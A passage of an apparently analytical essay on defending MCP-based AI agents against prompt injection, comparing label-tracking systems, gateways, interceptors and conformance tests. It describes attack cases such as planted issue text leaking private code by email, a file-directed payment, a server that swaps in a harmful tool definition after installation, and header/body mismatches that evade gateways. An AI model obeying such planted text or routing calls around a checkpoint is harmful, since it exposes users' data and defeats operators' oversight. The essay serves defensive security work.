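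Progent has a model draft the rules, but a solver can only compare a new policy with the old one, so it cannot check whether the first policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes hand-written rules as easy to get wrong. In Progent's main test, the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, and 1.0% of attacks still succeeded. Human review of the policies reduced this to zero.

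Some simpler schemes rely on labels for each tool. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a proposal by Tim Kellogg that marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can do something critical. The agent then avoids combining the two colours. Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools from written criteria. Microsoft suggests deriving default policies from MCP's tool annotations, for instance by always allowing tools marked as read-only and closed to the outside world. This is quick, but the policies are only as reliable as the labels that servers provide.

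A company probably does not need a detailed policy for every tool. In the issue-tracker example, one rule on the mail tool prevents the leak, no matter how many other tools the agent uses to read and search. Most of the effort should go into the few tools that send, publish, pay or delete.

### When labels spread too far, or not far enough

Under the label rule, one untrusted email can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. Costa and colleagues measured the effect by adding labels and policies to a basic agent that did not hide untrusted data. Its completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack environment and from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking. FIDES, which hides untrusted data, reached 47.6% in Slack and 52.5% in banking.

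Even FIDES often restricts too much. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), it flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which the agent read sensitive or untrusted data that did not affect its later action. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced the action only through the agent's choice of steps, a kind of influence FIDES does not claim to track.

Labeling each field of a result separately reduces the problem, as does restricting the answers a quarantined model can give. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe. But data could leak through any such relaxation. Garby and colleagues point out that when a system lets a value through under such an exception, nobody can tell from that run whether it was the harmless case the designers had in mind or a leak.

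The tracking code can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter failed to track an indirect dependency, so that a secret could determine a value labelled as public. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this to Python, which is hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built such a language and proved in Lean, a proof checker, that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. The proof rules out this kind of error, but the protection still depends on developers labelling the data sources correctly.

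### Tasks that take their plan from outside text

An agent cannot fully plan some tasks until it reads the relevant data. For example, a user may ask it to pay the bill in a file, or to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as dependent on data in this way, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack.

Separating the models does not help much here. In one of Garby and colleagues' runs, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. With the policies off, this gave an attacker who controlled the file the same power as in an ordinary agent.

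Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, allows limited exceptions. Its planning model can *endorse* a value, which means accepting it for an action despite its untrusted source. It does this when it writes the program, before it has seen any outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell by about ten percentage points or more on the two models tested, and no attack succeeded.

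Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user told the agent to make a payment according to a text file, which the attacker had replaced. The agent did what the user asked. A host can limit the damage by deciding beforehand which actions to allow, such as payments below a certain amount to known recipients, but a person would then have to approve a bill from a new supplier.

### Poisoned definitions and false content

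A planning model that never reads tool results still needs descriptions of the tools it can use. Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES does not hide them. A poisoned description from an MCP server could therefore reach the planner and lead it to propose a harmful call.

Labels still give some protection in that case. A policy that requires every recipient to have permission to read a message blocks the private code from going to an outsider, even when the attacker fully controls the planner. The more permissive mail policy would fail because it allows any message from a trusted context, and the host would wrongly count the poisoned definition as trusted. A host that connects to unknown servers should therefore treat their definitions as untrusted or replace them with its own.

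False content is harder to stop because it may not lead to any forbidden call. In the issue-tracker example, the stranger could write that a serious bug was already fixed, and the developer would receive a well-formed but wrong summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that text planted in a calendar could change the schedule an agent emails to the user's boss. The agent would still use the correct tool and email the correct person, who is allowed to read the schedule.

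A policy could require the message's content to be trusted as well, but then an agent could never forward a summary of outside mail. Labels can show the reader which parts came from a stranger. Deciding whether those parts are true requires other evidence, such as checking the code to see whether the bug is fixed. The model's judgement is useful for this.

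## What an interface standard would have to require

CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems can enforce a policy without relying on the model, but a developer usually has to tell them what each tool does and whose data it returns. A protocol could carry much of that information in its messages. It could also make it easier to block tool calls at a point the agent cannot bypass.

### Five commitments

In the issue-tracker example, the model has read a stranger's issue and the company's private code, and now proposes an email. Code outside the model could apply this rule:

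run the call only if (the tool is the one the user approved) and (the data's labels permit this recipient) and (the tool's effects are acceptable) and (the user's permission for this task covers the call).

To recognise an approved tool, the host needs a definition it can authenticate and compare with earlier versions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server. A policy written for the harmless version would not have applied to the later one.

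The host can check the recipient only if results carry source labels showing that a stranger wrote the issue and that only staff may read the code.

The host can judge a tool's effects only if the server declares them and something other than the server checks the declaration. Suppose a local database server labels its query tool as read-only. The host can start that server with a database key that permits only reading, so the database will reject any write if the label is false. If a remote server holds its own data, nobody outside it can make this check.

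To compare the call with the user's task, the server needs a credential that describes the task. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Anthropic, Google and IBM, recommends Rich Authorization Requests in its paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). This OAuth extension can limit a request to particular resources or tool arguments. Because it already exists, MCP's maintainers would not have to invent a format.

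None of this helps if the agent can avoid the code that applies the rule. A coding agent with a command line might contact a mail service without making an MCP call. The fifth commitment is therefore a checkpoint that every call has to pass.

| Commitment | What messages must carry | Who checks | What it stops | What it does not stop | Status in MCP 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated, versioned definitions | The definition, its version and a signature | The client, before the model reads it | Silent changes and impersonation | A harmful definition signed by its author; new code behind an old definition | Absent; servers state an unverified name and version |
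| Source labels on results | Who wrote each item and who may read it | The host, before each later call | Leaks caused by strangers' text that an honest server relays | False labels; false content | Absent; SEP-1913 did not make it into the revision |
| Declared effects with a check | Whether the tool reads, changes, deletes or contacts outsiders | A sandbox, network rule or limited credential | A tool doing more than it declares | Harm within the declared effects; misuse by a remote operator | Optional labels, untrusted by default, with no required check |
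| Authority limited to the task | The user, task, permitted action and expiry time | The server or the service behind it | Use of permissions left over from other work | A bad choice within the task | Optional authorization; tokens name a server and broad permissions, but no task |
| An unavoidable checkpoint | The tool's name and arguments in readable form | A host, gateway or sandbox | Any call the policy forbids | Any call the policy allows | Tool names in web headers; no required checkpoint, and human approval only recommended |

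### Where official guidance places the fault

The NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI both find fault with the standard as well as with the products built on it.

| Problem | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The standard makes authorization optional and gives clients and servers no way to exchange roles; many products have no login | The standard has no native support for fine-grained permissions; servers often request too much access |
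| Altered messages or definitions | The standard relies on the encrypted connection and does not check integrity itself | The standard has no provision for signing or verification |
| Unsafe input reaching commands | Products that pass it on without limits | Developers who assume that a model has made the input safe |
| Prompt injection | A systemic problem across agents and tools | The model, which cannot separate instructions from data |
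| Missing logs | The standard gives only basic guidance, and many products record little | Products that lack standard logs |

The NSA concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The Coalition for Secure AI goes further on one point, calling the trust that MCP assumes between clients, servers and outside services a fundamental architectural flaw.

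The coalition classes seven of its 34 listed threats as specific to MCP, eight as known threats that MCP changes or worsens, and 19 as conventional. These numbers don't count flaws in the standard. For example, one of the seven is that developers build overly powerful tools because they expect the model to use them correctly, but no MCP rule requires developers to build such tools. The conventional threats also aren't more serious just because there are more of them.

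Both documents predate the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). That revision removed sessions, which addressed several of the NSA's complaints about session identifiers, but its list of changes includes no message signatures or exchange of roles. The NSA also overstates one difference from older software when it writes that MCP often has servers query their clients, since in an ordinary tool call the client queries the server.

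Most of the recommendations are for people who build or run these systems:

- The NSA wants each tool confined by the operating system, and outgoing traffic sent through a proxy that permits only listed addresses.
- It also wants operators to log every call with its arguments and the identities involved, and to treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.
- The coalition advises developers to build narrow tools, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes.
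- For companies that can't accept the risk of an unapproved call, it suggests locking the host's settings so that ordinary users cannot turn off confirmation prompts.

The NSA suggests adding signatures to MCP messages, along with expiry times and protection against reuse. A signature would show whether a program between the client and server had altered a message. But signing would conflict with the NSA's advice to filter outputs, because removing a password from a signed result would invalidate the signature. The filter would need to sign the new version, and the host would need to trust the filter's key.

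The coalition recommends *remote attestation*, in which special hardware isolates a program and produces evidence of which program is running. This could partly fix the weakness that `postmark-mcp` exposed. If a remote operator replaced the approved program with one that copied mail, the evidence would change and the client could refuse to connect. Someone would still have to examine the approved program, since attestation cannot detect harmful code or mistakes.

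### What a gateway can inspect

A *gateway* is a program that forwards messages between clients and servers and can block some of them. A company can use one gateway to apply the same policy to many agents without changing each server.

Since July 2026, every MCP request over the web has to name its method and, for a tool call, the tool in its headers. For the mail tool, the headers might include:

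```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email
```

According to Model Context Protocol, gateways can authorize requests directly from these headers. The headers are enough to block the mail tool entirely, but not to allow mail to a contractor while blocking mail to a stranger, because the recipient is in the body of the request. A server can mark an argument to be copied into a header, but the protocol advises against this for personal information, which would include most email addresses.

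*Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, distinguishes gateways that read only headers from those that read whole messages. Reading only headers is faster, but both kinds of gateway must decrypt the connection. If the client has not been configured to connect to the gateway, it must trust a certificate issued for this decryption, usually by the company. A gateway that forwards traffic without decrypting it can base its decisions only on details such as the destination address.

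| Place to enforce a policy | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that reads headers | The server's address, the method and the tool's name | Most arguments, and all results |
| Gateway that reads whole messages | Definitions, arguments and results that pass through it | The user's request, local stdio calls and the host's built-in tools |
| Code inside the host | Potentially everything in the context window, and every proposed call | What a server does after it receives a call |
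| Operating-system sandbox | Files a local program opens and addresses it contacts | Who wrote the text behind an action, and anything on a remote machine |

A gateway that reads whole messages could record that an agent had received both private code and an issue written by a stranger. To use that record, it has to link the later email to the same conversation. The July revision removed the session identifier, which might have linked some of these calls. It also standardized the names of tracing fields that can follow a request through several programs, but clients don't have to send them, and a trace may cover only part of a conversation. The host can make the link because it assembles the context window itself.

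A company can make its gateway hard to bypass by blocking the agent's other outgoing connections and keeping the servers' credentials in the gateway, which adds them to the requests it approves. An agent that reached a server by another route would then have no credential to present. Gaikwad recommends this handling of credentials as the default. However, the gateway would hold credentials for many services and read all their traffic, so a break-in there could do more damage than a break-in at one server.

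Local servers need a different checkpoint because the stdio transport has no network path for a gateway to intercept. The company has to run a checking program in place of the server, put the check in the host, or rely on a sandbox.

Gateways are also hard to replace. Gaikwad examined twelve in early 2026 and found that none could replace another without changes to the client's or server's settings. They differed in how they handled clashing tool names, logins and failures. The twelve were a convenience sample, so the study does not establish how common the problem is. The NSA describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

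### Interceptors

MCP's maintainers have set up a working group to standardise checks of this kind. The protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, dated April 2026, describes two types of *interceptor*. A validator inspects a message and returns a pass or a fail. A mutator changes the message, such as by removing a customer's card number from a tool result before the model receives it.

An interceptor could run inside the host, beside a server, or as a remote service. The charter covers the model's own output as well as MCP calls, so an interceptor in the host could compare a proposed email with the user's request, which a gateway never receives. A remote interceptor can inspect only what the host sends it, so a company that used one to protect private code would have to share that code with the interceptor's operator.

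Some hosts already have similar features. Slides from Bloomberg (2026), whose staff hold three of the group's leadership posts, list Claude Code's hooks and OpenAI's guardrails as examples. A common format would let a bank write one rule and use it in several products. Without one, according to a talk at the MCP Dev Summit (2026), each company builds its own proxies, and the integration problem that MCP was meant to solve returns in the software between agents and servers.

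Interceptors would make a checkpoint easier to build and reuse, but the charter excludes the internal workings of hosts. The standard would define how an interceptor returns "fail", but the group does not plan to specify the code that makes a host call the interceptor and act on the result. If the host skips the interceptor, or runs it in a mode that only records violations, the tool call goes ahead.

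The work is unfinished. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026) reports that a refined proposal replaced the original, SEP-1763, in April, but WorkOS still described SEP-1763 as a draft in August. Developers can already try an early version written in Go, documented in pkg.go.dev's *MCP Interceptors* (2026), which includes a validator that blocks chosen tool calls. MCP Hangar's own checking program, which it describes as already in production, can record, warn about or block traffic.

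### Turning a written rule into a tested one

A rule in a specification protects users only if developers implement it correctly. *Conformance tests* are programs that run an implementation and check its behaviour against the specification.

The testing rule for Model Context Protocol (MCP) was adopted in SEP-2484, a Specification Enhancement Proposal. Before a proposal that changes observable behaviour can become final, someone must write a test scenario for it, and the scenario must pass on a working example of the feature. A separate file lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal and links each to a check or to a stated reason for not testing it. The proposal's sponsor confirms that the list is complete.

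The method suits some security rules much better than others. Two of the rules below are hypothetical.

| Rule | Possible test | How much the test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A server rejects a request whose headers and body name different tools | Send a mismatched request | Whether the server rejects it |
| A client asks again before calling a tool whose definition has changed (hypothetical) | Change a definition between two calls, give no approval, and watch for the second call | Whether the client makes the call without approval |
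| A server labels strangers' text as untrusted (hypothetical) | Use a test tracker with known authors | Whether the labels are right for that data, not whether a dishonest server will lie later |
| A host shows the user a call's arguments | None from messages alone | Nothing, because the display is inside the host |

The mismatched-header rule shows why such tests matter to security. If a server ignored the rule, a request could name a harmless tool in the header, which the gateway checks, and a forbidden one in the body, which the server acts on. The reliability of a header-based policy therefore depends on servers following the rule.

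SEP-2484 leaves large gaps because it does not apply to proposals finalised earlier and exempts advice on hardening a product. Most of the client's duties in a tool call, including human approval, are older recommendations, so the maintainers do not have to test them. Even if they did, a host that broke them would get at most a warning, because they are SHOULDs. The rules would have to be strengthened before they could be tested more strictly.

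The tests also affect how the maintainers grade development kits. According to Model Context Protocol, a kit must score 100% for the top tier and 80% for the second, with no minimum for the third. If every test counts equally, a second-tier kit could fail all the security tests as long as those tests made up no more than a fifth of the total. A separate pass mark for security would prevent that.

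A kit is only part of a finished product, so a host can use a top-tier kit and still run every call without asking. Carleton (2026), of Anthropic, announced a September talk introducing hosted tests for clients and servers already in use. A company could require that a server has recently passed these tests before connecting to it. This would catch careless operators, but a dishonest operator could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

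### The case against more protocol rules

One objection is that a server can falsify any information a protocol requires it to provide. MCP's designers accepted this objection when they called every tool annotation a hint.

The objection is strongest against source labels, because often only the server knows who wrote a text. Labels from honest servers would still help, and a host can ignore reassuring labels from servers it doesn't know. The other commitments require less trust in the server. A client calculates a definition's hash itself, a database can enforce a read-only key whatever the server has declared, and a gateway can refuse a call before the server receives it. A rule that requires a declaration is weak by itself and becomes much stronger when the declaration is tied to an independent check.

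Another objection is that strict rules slow adoption. MCP spread partly because servers are easy to build. Few clients supported its sampling feature, partly because the approval steps were hard to implement. A developer who finds the standard too demanding may return to private connectors with no common rules.

The July revision suggests that developers will accept mandatory changes under some conditions. It removed the opening handshake and broke compatibility, yet Model Context Protocol reported that all four top-tier development kits supported it on release day. The maintainers had allowed ten weeks for testing. But that change also made servers cheaper to run, whereas source labels would give server developers extra work that mainly protects other people's users. The easiest security rules to adopt are probably those that a kit can implement once for everyone, such as comparing definitions.

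Rules can also become stricter in stages, as the rule against unprompted questions did. Model Context Protocol announced a similar path for the issuer's name in login responses. Source labels could begin as an optional extension, but hosts would need a date after which they could treat missing labels as a fault. Without that date, hosts would still have to choose between constant prompts and trust in unlabelled text.

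Gaikwad compares today's MCP gateways with early HTTP proxies, which also behaved inconsistently until a series of standards defined what they had to do. This precedent supports common rules for gateways, but it is weaker evidence for source labels, which require servers to provide new information about their data.

The third objection is that hosts and operating systems can already enforce limits. The NSA's advice supports this by naming Windows and Linux security features that can confine a tool today. Such limits hold even when the server gives false information. But they have to be strong enough, and the coalition warns that ordinary containers, a common way to package MCP servers, are not a strong security boundary.

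Operating-system limits are also too coarse to prevent the issue-tracker leak, because a sandbox cannot distinguish mail to the contractor from mail to the stranger. To separate them, the host needs information on who may read the code, which the repository's operator has.

### What hosts can do alone

A host can already take several precautions without a new revision of MCP. It can store approved tool definitions and ask for approval again when they change, block tools that are not on an approved list, run local servers in a sandbox, and require approval for tools that send, publish, pay or delete. It can also treat every tool result as untrusted text, but it would then block or question many harmless actions.

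Hosts can partly avoid that drawback for servers they know well. GitHub's coding agent, for example, can do so with the labels from GitHub's own server. A host's developers can write similar rules for a few popular servers, but not for every server a user might add.

The case for including source labels and task-limited authority in the standard is strongest, because both require one party to tell another something in a form that both understand. The tracker's operator knows who wrote an issue and has to pass that on, and the mail server has to learn what the user permitted for this task. Pairs of companies could make private agreements, but these would multiply just as private connectors did before MCP. The host can already pin definitions and require approval for dangerous calls, so a mandatory rule would mainly ensure that careless developers use these protections too.
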